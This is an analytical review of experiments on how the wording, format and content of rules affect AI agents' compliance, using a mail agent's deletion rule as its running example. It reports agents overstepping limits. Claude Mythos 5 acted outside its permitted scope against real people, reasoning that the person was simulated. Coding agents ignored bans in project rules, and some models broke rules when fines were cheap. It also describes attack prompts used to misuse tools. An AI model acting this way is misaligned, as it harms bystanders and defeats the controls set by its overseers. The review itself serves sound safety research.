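### The same constraints as prose and as code

A formal notation such as `"maximum": 50` differs from an opaque code because the model can understand the word, though it also has to know how the notation works. *ConCodeEval* (Kammakomati, Pimparkhede and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 602 sets of constraints on data, such as the type of a field or the largest number allowed. Each set was written in five ways: in natural language, in the data formats JSON, YAML and XML, and in Python.

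There were two tasks. In the writing task, a model had to produce data that obeyed every constraint, and a program checked the result. In the checking task, the model saw some data along with the constraints and had to say whether the data obeyed them, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. These are the results for the strongest model, Llama 3 70B, with JSON data and no worked examples:

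| Form of the constraints | Writing, % correct | Checking, % correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 75.2 | 67.7 | not reported |
| JSON | 62.8 | 67.0 | 208 |
| YAML | 56.0 | 71.0 | 135 |
| XML | 28.4 | 70.3 | 365 |
| Python | 24.7 | 57.2 | not reported |

In the writing task, all six models did better with natural language than with JSON. The checking task showed no such pattern, and Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher with YAML and XML than with natural language. This suggests that natural language isn't simply easier for models to understand, because then it should have helped in both tasks.

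Unfamiliarity with the task's requirements may explain much of the gap in writing. When Kammakomati and colleagues added three worked examples, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 28.4 to 56.4 percent with XML constraints and from 24.7 to 56.2 percent with Python ones. They didn't report a score for the prose version with examples. The prose also explained how the constraints were organized, which may account for part of its advantage.

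Models have improved much since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Newer comparisons have found smaller differences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on readings from safety sensors, presented as tables and as prose. Tables had no consistent advantage, and one model, GPT-4o, did significantly better with prose.

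The overdose study by Al Nahian and colleagues bears more directly on opaque codes. Models predicted which patients would have an overdose from medical histories written either as standard codes, such as N18.9, or as descriptions, such as "Chronic kidney disease, unspecified". When predicting overdoses in the next seven days, GPT-4o scored 52.7 with codes and 54.3 with descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. Without training on the task, both models did better with descriptions in every comparison, by 1.6 to 6.8 points. After training, GPT-4o did about equally well with either form when it had the full histories.

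Replacing sentences with well-known codes shortened the prompt and reduced accuracy only slightly. But a patient's history contains many codes, so misreading one may hardly change the prediction, whereas an agent that misreads the only code forbidding deletion misses the entire rule.

Tang's headers, such as `[L]TS` for "use the language TypeScript", are a safer way to compress instructions because much of the meaning is still visible. Neither study tested private codes that depend completely on a legend.

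### When a legend saves tokens

Suppose that a limit takes *p* tokens as a sentence and *c* tokens as a code, and that it appears *n* times. Writing the sentence every time costs *np* tokens. Using the code costs *nc* tokens, plus *p* + *c* for the legend entry, which contains the code and the sentence. The code is cheaper when

*np* > *p* + *c* + *nc*, or *n* > (*p* + *c*)/(*p* − *c*).

With a 40-token sentence and a 4-token code, this gives 44/36, or about 1.22, so the code saves tokens from the second use onwards. With a 10-token sentence and the same code, it gives 14/6, or about 2.33, so the limit must appear at least three times for the code to save tokens.

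A readable tag can have a legend too. If the tag takes 8 tokens, the totals are:

| Times the limit appears | Sentence each time | Code and legend | Tag and legend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 56 |
| 2 | 80 | 52 | 64 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 164 | 288 |

Most of the saving comes from not repeating the sentence. With thirty tools, the opaque code saves only 124 tokens more than the tag, and the tag still means something if the legend disappears. The tag therefore seems the better choice for nearly any agent. If the limit applies to every tool, the developer can also state it once in the system prompt for 40 tokens and use no labels.

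Unused entries make a legend less worthwhile. A legend for twenty such limits takes 880 tokens no matter how many of them the tools use, so the codes need to appear at least 25 times in total to save any tokens.

Codes also usually save little money. Many providers charge less for text that a developer sends repeatedly. In the *MetaHarmonizer* test, rereading 143.2 million tokens at this lower rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $14.32, or ten cents per million. At that price, replacing thirty full sentences with codes and a legend would save about one dollar over 10,000 calls to the model. Larger models cost more, and the saved space may matter in a crowded context window, but such small savings are little reason to choose a code that the model might misread.

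### Why tests of output formats don't answer the question

Research on JSON and other structured formats often concerns what a model writes. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks, asking for answers either in free text or in a format such as JSON or XML. It defines the format tax as the free-text score minus the score in the required format.

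All six open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worse on average on the reasoning problems when they had to answer in a set format. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, not from software that forced the output to be valid. Three of the four closed models lost almost no accuracy or even improved when they were asked for the format without that software. Letting a model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

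These tests kept the problem the same and changed only the form of the answer. A model could understand the question and still lose points because writing JSON disrupted its reasoning. A developer therefore can't use the result to predict whether a model will understand `M07`, or a limit written in JSON. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to tool calls, where the format affects whether the call is correct.

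An agent reads the limit and then writes a structured tool call. If writing the call makes its reasoning worse, this could happen whether the limit was a code or a sentence. An experiment that compares `M07` with a full sentence should therefore require the same kind of tool call in both versions.

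## Whether the wording of a limit changes obedience to it

A model can understand `NO_DELETE` and still delete the message. Researchers test whether wording affects obedience by giving agents the same rule in different words and counting how often they follow it. The results so far conflict. In the most direct comparison, short tags and full sentences worked equally well, but in a newer experiment one model's compliance rate ranged from 17 to 72 percent depending on how a single rule was phrased.

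### The same constraints in three forms

The direct comparison is Tang's study of programming constraints, which covered 11 models and 16 coding tasks. Most of the tasks were small programs such as a task board, a chat server or a rate limiter, and each came with six constraints. One constraint, on how to style a web page, looked like this:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Header of tags | `[Y]CSS_MODULES [!Y]NO_TW` |
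| Compact sentences | CSS Modules only, no Tailwind |
| Full sentences | Use CSS Modules for all styling. Do not use Tailwind |

CSS Modules keeps styling in separate files, and Tailwind (`TW`) is an alternative toolkit. The exclamation mark in the header stands for a ban.

The main test of compliance used 12 of the tasks, seven combinations of models and three wordings, for a total of 252 runs, of which 247 finished. In each run, one agent designed the program, another wrote it and a third audited it. A scoring program then searched the code for patterns such as forbidden imports and calculated the share of the six constraints that the code satisfied.

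### What the tags saved

The headers cut constraint text by 71 percent, but the saving over a whole prompt depends on how much of the prompt is constraints. In Tang's prompts, constraints written as full sentences took up about 36 percent of the length. Cutting that share by 71 percent would shorten the prompt by about 26 percent, which is close to the 25.5 percent measured for the designer's prompt. The saving was 47.7 percent for the agent that wrote the code and 30.5 percent over all three stages. In longer prompts, where constraints take up a smaller share, the saving can fall to the few percent mentioned earlier.

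The 71 percent figure is based on character counts, and Tang describes the token savings as estimates. Character counts can be a poor guide to token counts, as the failed attempt with Classical Chinese showed. A developer who wants to save tokens should therefore count the tokens in each version with the model's own tokenizer.

### Compliance in the three forms

Tang found almost no difference in compliance:

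| Form | Runs | All constraints | Ordinary | Default-opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header of tags | 82 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.915 |
| Compact sentences | 81 | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.895 |
| Full sentences | 84 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 0.905 |

Before the test, Tang labelled two of the six constraints in each task as default-opposing, meaning that they forbid what the model would normally do. Across all three wordings, models satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of the default-opposing ones. This gap of 9.3 percentage points is more than ten times the largest overall difference between wordings.

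Of the 47 failures in 1,482 checks, 46 involved default-opposing constraints. Tang sorted all 47 into three groups:

- In 36 cases the model fell back on its usual method. All of these came from two web tasks, where models wrote styling directly into the page despite an instruction not to.
- In 10 cases Tang blamed a conflict between constraints, or between a constraint and the standard way of doing the job outside web styling.
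- One case was an isolated lapse over type annotations.

Some of these failures were partly due to the task itself. One of the two web tasks required CSS Modules, which need a separate file, but also required all the output in a single file, so the two constraints were hard to satisfy together under any wording.

### When a rule opposes the model's habits

Because most of the failures involved web styling, Tang ran a smaller test, with 36 runs on one model (Claude Opus), of eight other constraints that went against the model's defaults. The model never broke seven of them, including bans on Python's logging module and on a common way of formatting text. The eighth banned `urllib`, a standard Python library for working with web addresses, and the model broke it in all nine runs, whichever wording it received.

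The model followed the ban only in part. It made its web requests by the permitted method but used `urllib.parse`, part of the banned library, to split up the addresses. Tang suggests that the model may have fallen back on a familiar tool, or that the ban may have been too broad for the model to connect with this minor use. Similarly, an agent given the deletion rule might stop calling `delete_email` but still empty the trash.

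*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on fixing bugs in open-source projects whose written rules banned contributions from AI. None of the agents ever declined when they had to find the rules themselves. When a file that the agent loads at the start contained the ban word for word, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents still never declined.

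The agents responded better to rules that asked for an extra step. Quoting a rule about disclosing AI assistance raised compliance from 37 to 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40 to 76 percent for GPT-5.5, so at least these two were reading the file. When an agent broke a ban, Yang and colleagues sent it one message that named the clause and asked it to withdraw its work. Compliance with this request ranged from 0 to 23 percent across agents.

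These results probably overstate how readily an agent breaks a hard limit. The user had asked for the fix, so the ban in the project's files conflicted with a direct request. The agents also worked in a sandbox that counted preparing a contribution as submitting it, even though an agent could reasonably have prepared one and left the user to decide whether to submit it. Still, a clearly worded ban was not enough to stop the agents from finishing the job.

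A mail agent can easily follow a rule against deleting messages while it is answering questions about the inbox. When the user asks for a tidy inbox, the rule goes against what the agent would do by default, because deleting messages is the obvious way to tidy one. A developer who tests the rule only on requests that give the agent no reason to delete anything will learn little about whether the agent obeys it when deleting would help with the task.

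### How much weight the null result can bear

Tang's result supports using readable tags for ordinary programming constraints. It doesn't extend to opaque codes like `M07`, and Tang advises developers to use terms the model learned in training.

The test also left little room for wording to make a difference. Wording is most likely to matter for a rule that models follow about half the time, and few of Tang's constraints were like that. Models satisfied the ordinary constraints almost every time, but they broke the styling constraint in 81 percent of runs on one web task and 90 percent on the other. These two tasks account for most of the failures, yet they provide only about 14 runs per wording.

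Tang did not find a clear difference between tags and full sentences, but this doesn't show that the two are equivalent. To show that, a researcher would have to choose in advance the largest acceptable difference and then test whether the real difference is smaller, which Tang acknowledges not doing. The 95 percent confidence interval for tags minus full sentences runs from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points. This rules out a large average effect in these tasks, but a difference of two points would matter a great deal for a hard limit.

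Tang reports a difference of −0.003 between tags and full sentences, which would put the full sentences ahead, but the means in the table put the tags ahead by 0.002. Both differences are tiny, so the conclusion still holds, but the sign is not evidence for either form.

The other problem concerns Tang's C3 constraints, which prohibit a particular method. Tang gives failure rates of 17.1 percent for tags, 12.3 percent for compact sentences and 16.9 percent for full sentences. Those rates imply about 38 failures, but the corrected total for C3 is 20, so the rates probably date from before Tang corrected the scoring program. The compliance table implies about 7, 6 and 8 failures respectively, which add up to nearly the corrected total and show no advantage for any wording.

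Tang fixed several bugs in the scoring program, which reduced the number of reported failures from 73 to 47. One bug had made the program count a banned word as a violation even when it appeared only in a comment. The review covered all 67 failures that remained after the first fix but only 30 of the roughly 1,400 passes, so it was much better at finding false alarms than missed violations. Tang describes the review in one place as the author's own and in another as the work of four language models.

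Tang, the study's only author, works at Tencent, and all the experiments ran through one Tencent coding application. The application may add its own instructions to every prompt. This wouldn't favour one wording, but it could make all three wordings perform more alike than they would elsewhere.

### Passing constraints from one agent to another

Agents often hand work to other agents, and a limit can change form in the handoff. Tang tested this with a designer agent and a coder agent. In one version, the coder received the designer's document and the original constraint text, and in the other it received only the document.

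Claude Opus scored 0.944 both with the original text and without it, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, scored 0.985 with it and 0.958 without it. Each version had only about 12 runs per model, so even for Opus the confidence interval for the difference extends 6.6 points either way. Tang also had to discard the first 18 DeepSeek files because they were byte-for-byte identical, apparently because of a platform fault.

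The coder did well without the original text because the designer had restated the constraints in prose. A capable model can therefore pass constraints on accurately at least once. This may not hold for a chain of ten agents, or for an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own session. Tang's full sentences come to roughly 100 tokens, at four characters per token, so a developer can attach the original text at every hand-off without adding much length.

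Asking another model to check the result is a weaker safeguard. In the three-stage runs, the auditor and the scoring program disagreed 40 times, and the auditor was more lenient in 29 of those cases. A developer should measure compliance by what the agent did, such as which messages are missing from the mailbox, rather than by another model's assessment.

### Phrasings that did make a difference

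Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a rule that agents obey only part of the time. The rule required a marker comment, `# @tracked`, in every Python function that the agent added or changed. They put it on the last line of each project's instruction file in one of four phrasings and ran each agent three times on 86 tasks. The figures are the percentage of sessions in which every function had the marker:

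| Phrasing (shortened) | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 |
| The same, because our audit system uses it | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 |
| If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5 percent with every phrasing. The other three did worse with the conditional version than with the direct instruction, whether or not the direct instruction included a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a condition is easier to overlook because the agent first has to notice that it applies. This fits the lower scores on conditional constraints that Qi and colleagues found.

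The last row is the most relevant to the mail agent. "Never delete an email without the user's approval" has the same structure as "Never add or modify a function without the comment". That structure cut Sonnet 5's compliance to 17.3 percent, from 71.6 percent with the direct instruction. The difference for Opus 5 was smaller and could be due to chance.

A developer could try rewriting the deletion rule as "Before deleting any email, ask the user for approval." This may or may not help, since forgetting a comment is a different mistake from deleting someone's mail. There was also only one sentence for each phrasing, so the particular words may have caused part of the difference. A safer version might include both the required step and the ban.

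Differences between models matter as much as differences between phrasings. Adding a reason tripled compliance for gpt-oss-120b, lowered it for Sonnet 5 and left it unchanged for Opus 5. A developer who finds the best wording for one model can't assume it will still be best after an upgrade.

The wording of the marker rule mattered, but the text around it seemed to matter much less. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, kept the wording of a nearly identical rule fixed and varied the files around it. In the main test, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance stayed between 60 and 68 percent whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and wherever in the file the rule appeared. Extra instruction files had no detectable effect either, even when one told the agent not to write marker comments.

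McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contradictory instruction. For the rule's position and the number of files, the data don't rule out an effect of up to about six points. The coding task made a far bigger difference. Agents followed the rule for 84 percent of functions when building a button and 45 percent when reworking a sidebar.

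### Layouts for lists of rules and policies

Changing the layout of a list of rules, but not the rules themselves, usually has a small effect on obedience. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple writing rules, such as words to include or avoid. Eliav presented the rules as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), unformatted text, prose or a table. Markdown and unformatted text usually scored within about two points of each other, and neither was reliably better.

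With 40 rules, Gemini Flash did 18 points worse with prose than with unformatted text, while the other four models' scores differed by less than one point between the two. Many of Gemini Flash's failed answers contained no essay, only what looked like leftover notes from checking the rules. An average over all five models would have hidden this failure.

The number of rules mattered much more than their layout. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94 percent of answers when there were 10 rules and in 24 percent when there were 40. If it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10, it would have satisfied all 40 about 77 percent of the time. With 80 rules, hardly any answer from any model followed them all. Removing twenty minor style rules may therefore do more than reformatting them to make a mail agent obey its deletion rule.

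Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, come closer to the mail agent. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent has tools and must follow a company's written policy. A GPT-5.4 agent worked either from the ordinary prose policy or with a workflow graph, which sets out the policy as a network of steps and decisions. This table shows how many tasks the agent got right in all four attempts:

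| Domain | Must refuse: prose | Must refuse: graph | Must act: prose | Must act: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 18 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Retail | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 20 of 36 | 11 of 36 |
| Telecom | 9 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 1 of 19 | 1 of 19 |

The graph may have helped the agent refuse forbidden requests, but the gain was only two tasks in one domain and three in another. In retail it also made the agent much worse at carrying out permitted requests. A developer who counted only violations would choose the graph and might not notice this decline. The graph also spelled out the order of the steps, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

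### Information-matched controls

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Research on output formats offers a useful way to separate their effects, though it otherwise has little bearing on limits. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, investigated why models did worse at mathematics when they had to answer in JSON. The JSON instructions were far longer than the usual "think step by step" prompt and asked for more analysis, so either difference could have caused the drop.

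Fan therefore added an information-matched control, a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON version but let the model answer freely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent with the short prompt, 80.7 percent with the detailed prose and 52.5 percent with JSON. The total loss of 36.2 points splits into two parts:

- 88.7 − 80.7 = 8.0 points, from the longer and more demanding instructions
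- 80.7 − 52.5 = 28.2 points, from the format

Even this control did not account for the limit on output length, which cut off nearly half of Haiku's JSON answers. Quadrupling the limit raised Haiku's JSON score to 84.0 percent, so most of the format's apparent effect on Haiku came from truncated answers. GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem, but its score still fell by 19 points with the JSON format.

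The same method would work for limits. A researcher could give agents the bare sentence, the full warning in prose, and the full warning as tags with a legend. Comparing the bare sentence with the prose warning would show the effect of the added information, though the added length could also affect the result. Comparing the prose with the tags would show the effect of the form, if the legend contained every exception in the prose. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) proposes a similar comparison between an executable policy and equivalent prose, in which the prose must keep every threshold, priority rule and exception.

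*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) compared two formats of the same policy on a related task, in which a model screened 927 prompts for passwords, personal data and other sensitive material. Accuracy was 96.8 percent when the policy was written as structured plain text and 90.7 percent when it was written as JSON. Replacing the policy with irrelevant text of the same length gave 61.4 percent, slightly worse than a one-line instruction with no policy. Most of the policy's benefit therefore clearly came from its content, not its length.

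The accuracy figures overstate the difference that matters for a limit, which is how many sensitive prompts the model missed. It missed 13 of 368 with the plain-text policy and, judging by the reported rate, about 27 with JSON. JSON also produced fewer false alarms. If those misses and false alarms were the only errors, JSON's accuracy would be about 96 percent. The reported figure is 90.7 percent, so there must be some other kind of error, perhaps prompts that the model sent for human review.

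Twice as many misses is still a serious difference. But Park and colleagues had refined the plain-text policy over three editing sessions, which may have given it an advantage. Their model also only classified prompts, so it had no task of its own that it could finish faster by ignoring the policy.

### Why 97 percent says little about a hard limit

An average compliance rate of 97 percent can include very different results for individual rules. In Tang's study, the average combined constraints that models never broke with one that they broke in 90 percent of runs. If the deletion rule were one of six constraints and the agent always followed the other five, it could break the deletion rule in 18 percent of runs and still average 97 percent.

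Small differences also grow over many actions. Tang reasonably calls a gap of 0.3 percentage points negligible for programming constraints. But suppose that an agent never breaks a limit with one wording and breaks it in 0.3 percent of actions with another. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 200 actions with the second wording is

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The user would have a 45 percent chance of losing mail. Low failure rates are also expensive to demonstrate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent, or roughly 3/*p* trials:

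| Failure rate per action | Chance of a violation in 200 actions | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 45% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 29,956 |

Showing that an agent breaks a limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, or about 4,700 trials if there is one violation. Tang had 247 finished runs, so even a constraint that was never broken could have a true failure rate of up to 1.2 percent. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that declined in 0 of 30 runs could still have a true rate of declining of up to 11.6 percent.

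Comparing two wordings takes even more trials. A researcher would need about 7,800 trials of each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.3 and 0.1 percent. None of the experiments on wording ran close to that many for a single rule. These experiments can show which wording agents follow more often when violations are common, but not which wording further reduces violations that are already rare.

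These calculations assume independent trials, but real failures cluster. On the airline tasks that required a refusal, Kang and colleagues found that the agent with the prose policy succeeded in 86.5 percent of single attempts. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, it would have succeeded four times in a row on about 56 percent of them. It did so on 75 percent, because it handled most tasks reliably and failed repeatedly on a few. McMillan also found clustering within sessions, where agents tended to follow the marker rule less as they wrote more functions.

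Running the same easy request 3,000 times would therefore prove little about the deletion rule. A tester would learn more by varying the request, the contents of the mailbox and when in the session the agent has a reason to delete something.

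## What a fuller warning adds

The full warning for the mail agent adds scope, a consequence and an exception to the bare sentence. A developer could also add how severe the loss would be, or which requests to turn down. Experiments cover some of these additions much better than others:

| What the extra words carry | Example for the mail agent | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Specific danger | This tool erases messages at once and skips the trash | One direct test, combined with inputs to refuse |
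| Inputs to refuse | Reject any request to delete a whole folder | The same test |
| Severity | DANGER: will cause permanent loss | Only indirect, from the size of a fine |
| Reason | Some of these messages are legal records | One comparison, with opposite results in different models |
| Scope | This includes filters and emptying the trash | Only indirect, from a sentence about user pressure |
| Exceptions | You may discard drafts that you wrote in this session | Only indirect, from a manager's permission |

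### A warning in the tool description

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, tested a system called SpellSmith. It adds warnings to tools that may have a common kind of security flaw, in which untrusted text reaches a sensitive operation such as opening a file or running a command. Developers normally repair such a flaw in the tool's code, and the repairs that Shi and colleagues examined changed 204 lines on average. SpellSmith leaves the code alone and adds four things to the description:

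- the sensitive operation that the tool can perform
- the arguments that may contain untrusted text
- the kinds of flaw that may be present
- the requests and inputs to reject, and what to check before calling the tool

The test used 792 prompts written to make an agent misuse real tools. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by 2026. Shi and colleagues compared SpellSmith's warning with no warning, with a generic statement about this kind of flaw, and with a specific warning about the wrong flaw. They also tried each version with a reflection step, in which the model reconsiders the user's intent, the chosen tool and the arguments before the call runs. The counts in this table follow from the percentages they report:

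| Warning in the description | Attempts that succeeded | Prompts that succeeded at least once | The same, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 506 of 792 | 25 of 792 |
| Generic | 21.6% | 225 of 792 | 12 of 792 |
| Specific but wrong | 9.9% | 101 of 792 | 4 of 792 |
| Specific and correct | 6.7% | 72 of 792 | 1 of 792 |

The correct warning prevented most of the misuse, but reflection prevented even more. With no warning, reflection cut the share of successful attempts from 56.6 to 2.2 percent. The drop could come from the model evaluating the danger just before it acts, or from the reflection step's own list of things to check. But reflection requires extra processing around each tool call, while a warning adds only its tokens.

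### Why a wrong warning beat a generic one

The total drop from no warning to the correct warning was 49.9 points, which splits into three parts:

- 56.6 − 21.6 = 35.0 points, from having any warning
- 21.6 − 9.9 = 11.7 points, from making the warning specific
- 9.9 − 6.7 = 3.2 points, from naming the right flaw

Naming the right flaw therefore added surprisingly little. Even the 3.2 points are uncertain, because the 792 prompts targeted only 130 tools, and prompts for the same tool probably succeed or fail together.

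Shi and colleagues don't explain why the wrong warning worked so well. One possible reason is that all the flaws involve untrusted text reaching a sensitive operation, so a model warned about dangerous file paths may also check web addresses more carefully. The specific warnings may also have been longer or given clearer instructions about what to reject.

A less welcome explanation is that specific warnings made GPT-4o more reluctant to use the tool for any request, which would explain why even the wrong warning worked. A researcher could check this by comparing how often the model refuses harmless requests under each of the four versions.

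Every prompt in the study's benchmark was an attack, so an agent that refused all requests would have got a perfect score. The reflection step could also make an agent refuse permitted requests, since a model asked to look for problems may find some that aren't there. Safeguards can greatly reduce an agent's usefulness in ways such a benchmark would miss. In Kang and colleagues' retail test, a workflow graph nearly halved success on permitted requests.

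The mail agent's problem also differs from the one in this test. A malicious prompt may contain signs of bad intent, which a warning can help the model recognize. A user who asks for a tidy inbox has no bad intent, and the idea of deleting messages comes from the agent. The SpellSmith results are good evidence that models read and use warnings in tool descriptions, but a warning may be less effective than those results suggest when it forbids the agent's own preferred method.

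### What tool descriptions contain in practice

Most tools have no such warning. Shi and colleagues collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents, and sorted them by content:

| Content of the description | Share of tools | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Basic function only | 65% | 15 |
| Some limits on use, such as input requirements | 28% | 97 |
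| Security restrictions or guidance against misuse | 7% | 264 |

Descriptions of individual arguments had even less security guidance, at under 2 percent. This is unfortunate because the argument description seems a natural place to list inputs that a tool should refuse.

The descriptions with security guidance were much longer, though some of the extra length probably covered other things. Lengthening thirty tool descriptions from 15 tokens each to 264 would add about 7,500 tokens to every prompt. At the discounted price mentioned earlier, this would cost only about $7.50 over 10,000 model calls.

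Many descriptions also have more basic faults, and a detailed warning is little help if the description gets the tool's arguments wrong. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,831 MCP servers for 18 kinds of flaw and found wrong explanations of arguments in 3,449 servers and missing explanations of what a tool returns in 3,093.

Wang and colleagues then altered descriptions and measured which tools models chose. Flaws in explaining what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect, at 11.6 percent, followed by inaccuracies at 8.8 percent. When several servers did the same job, a server whose description met their standard had a 72 percent chance of being chosen, compared with 20 percent by random choice.

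These figures measure which tool a model picks, so they don't show whether it obeys a warning after picking one. But the choice of tool can determine whether the model considers a warning at all. Suppose a mail agent can remove messages with either `delete_email` or `clean_folder`, and only `delete_email` carries the deletion rule. A model might choose `clean_folder` because its description fits the request better. The developer should put the rule on both tools or state it once in the system prompt.

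### Consequences and penalties

Telling an agent what happens if it breaks a rule can make it less likely to obey. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a simulated company. An environmental rule in the system prompt covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked the required certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200.

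Okamoto and colleagues wrote the rule either as a command or as a neutral statement that a regulation existed. Some versions added a fine and the likelihood of an audit. These are the percentages of runs in which five of the models chose a certified supplier:

| Model | Command | Command with small, unlikely fine | Neutral statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
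| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 32 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

The other seven models stayed at 84 percent or higher when the command came with a small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so small drops could be due to chance, but the drops for Gemini and Gemma are far too large for that.

The arithmetic of the fine explains why it might backfire. Breaking the rule saves $5,200 − $2,800 = $2,400. If *q* is the chance of a fine of *F* dollars, the expected gain from breaking the rule is

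2,400 − *qF*.

The small fine was $2,400, the same as the gain from breaking the rule, so breaking it was profitable unless a fine was certain. With the largest fine, $7,200, breaking the rule was profitable only if the chance of a fine was below one third, and the prompt described an audit as likely. Gemini's compliance returned to 100 percent with this fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the pattern to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

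A fine penalizes someone for getting caught, whereas "Deleted mail may be impossible to recover" describes a harm to the user. The experiment doesn't show that mentioning a harm has the same effect as a fine. But a mild consequence, such as "deleted mail stays in the trash for 30 days", could make deletion seem acceptable to an agent that weighs harms against benefits. A developer who includes a consequence should first state the rule as absolute, then test whether the added sentence helps.

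The neutral statement did worse than the command in most models, but the neutral version, as printed in the paper, removed information as well as the command. It mentions a regulation on purchases over $1,000 but not certified suppliers, so the model had to work out what the regulation required from a column in the list of suppliers. A smaller change of wording gives more direct evidence that firmer wording improves compliance. Compliance by Grok and DeepSeek collapsed when the verb changed from "expects" to "recommends". For a hard limit, a developer should use "must not" or "never".

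### Facts about harm, without a prohibition

A model can predict that an action would hurt someone and still take it. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access without its usual safeguards, and it went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs.

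Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They edited the session summary that the model worked from, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and unconnected to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued in every run they observed.

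Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section that explicitly forbade the action. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent, but even 3 percent is too high for a hard limit.

In this replay, the facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, while the prohibition prevented most of the harmful actions. The researchers describe "motivated reasoning", in which Mythos 5 argued invalidly that the person was simulated and that it could therefore carry on. A statement of fact may make such arguments easier than a prohibition does, because the model still has to conclude that it should stop. The SpellSmith warnings included instructions about what to reject, which may be one reason they worked better than facts alone did here.

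This suggests that, for the mail agent, "These messages belong to a real customer and can't be recovered" is a poor substitute for "Never delete them." The replay doesn't show whether the facts made the prohibition more effective, because the researchers tested the prohibition only with all 16 additions already in place. The prohibition was in a session summary and might have had more effect in the system prompt.

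Newer models did better in a broader test by Järviniemi and colleagues, which used 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of harmful action in 60 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

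### Reasons for a rule

Prompt-writing guides often advise developers to explain their rules. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a way to govern autonomous agents, gives the same advice, based on research into how people comply with rules. It compares a short rule against sending user data externally with a longer one that bans sending it "without explicit authorization" and gives a reason. Because the longer rule also adds a condition, an experiment using this pair couldn't show that the reason made the difference.

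The marker-comment experiment is a better test because Tsuchida and colleagues added a reason to an otherwise similar instruction. The reason had opposite effects in different models. But the rule was already clear, and the reason ("our audit system uses it") didn't help determine which functions needed the comment, so the experiment mainly tested whether a reason makes a model more likely to follow a clear rule.

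A reason might be more useful when the rule doesn't clearly cover a case. If the warning explains that the user wants to be able to recover every message, the mail agent can infer that it must not empty the trash, even if the rule doesn't mention the trash. A researcher could test this by giving the agent the rule with and without the reason, mentioning the trash in neither version, and counting how often the agent empties it with each.

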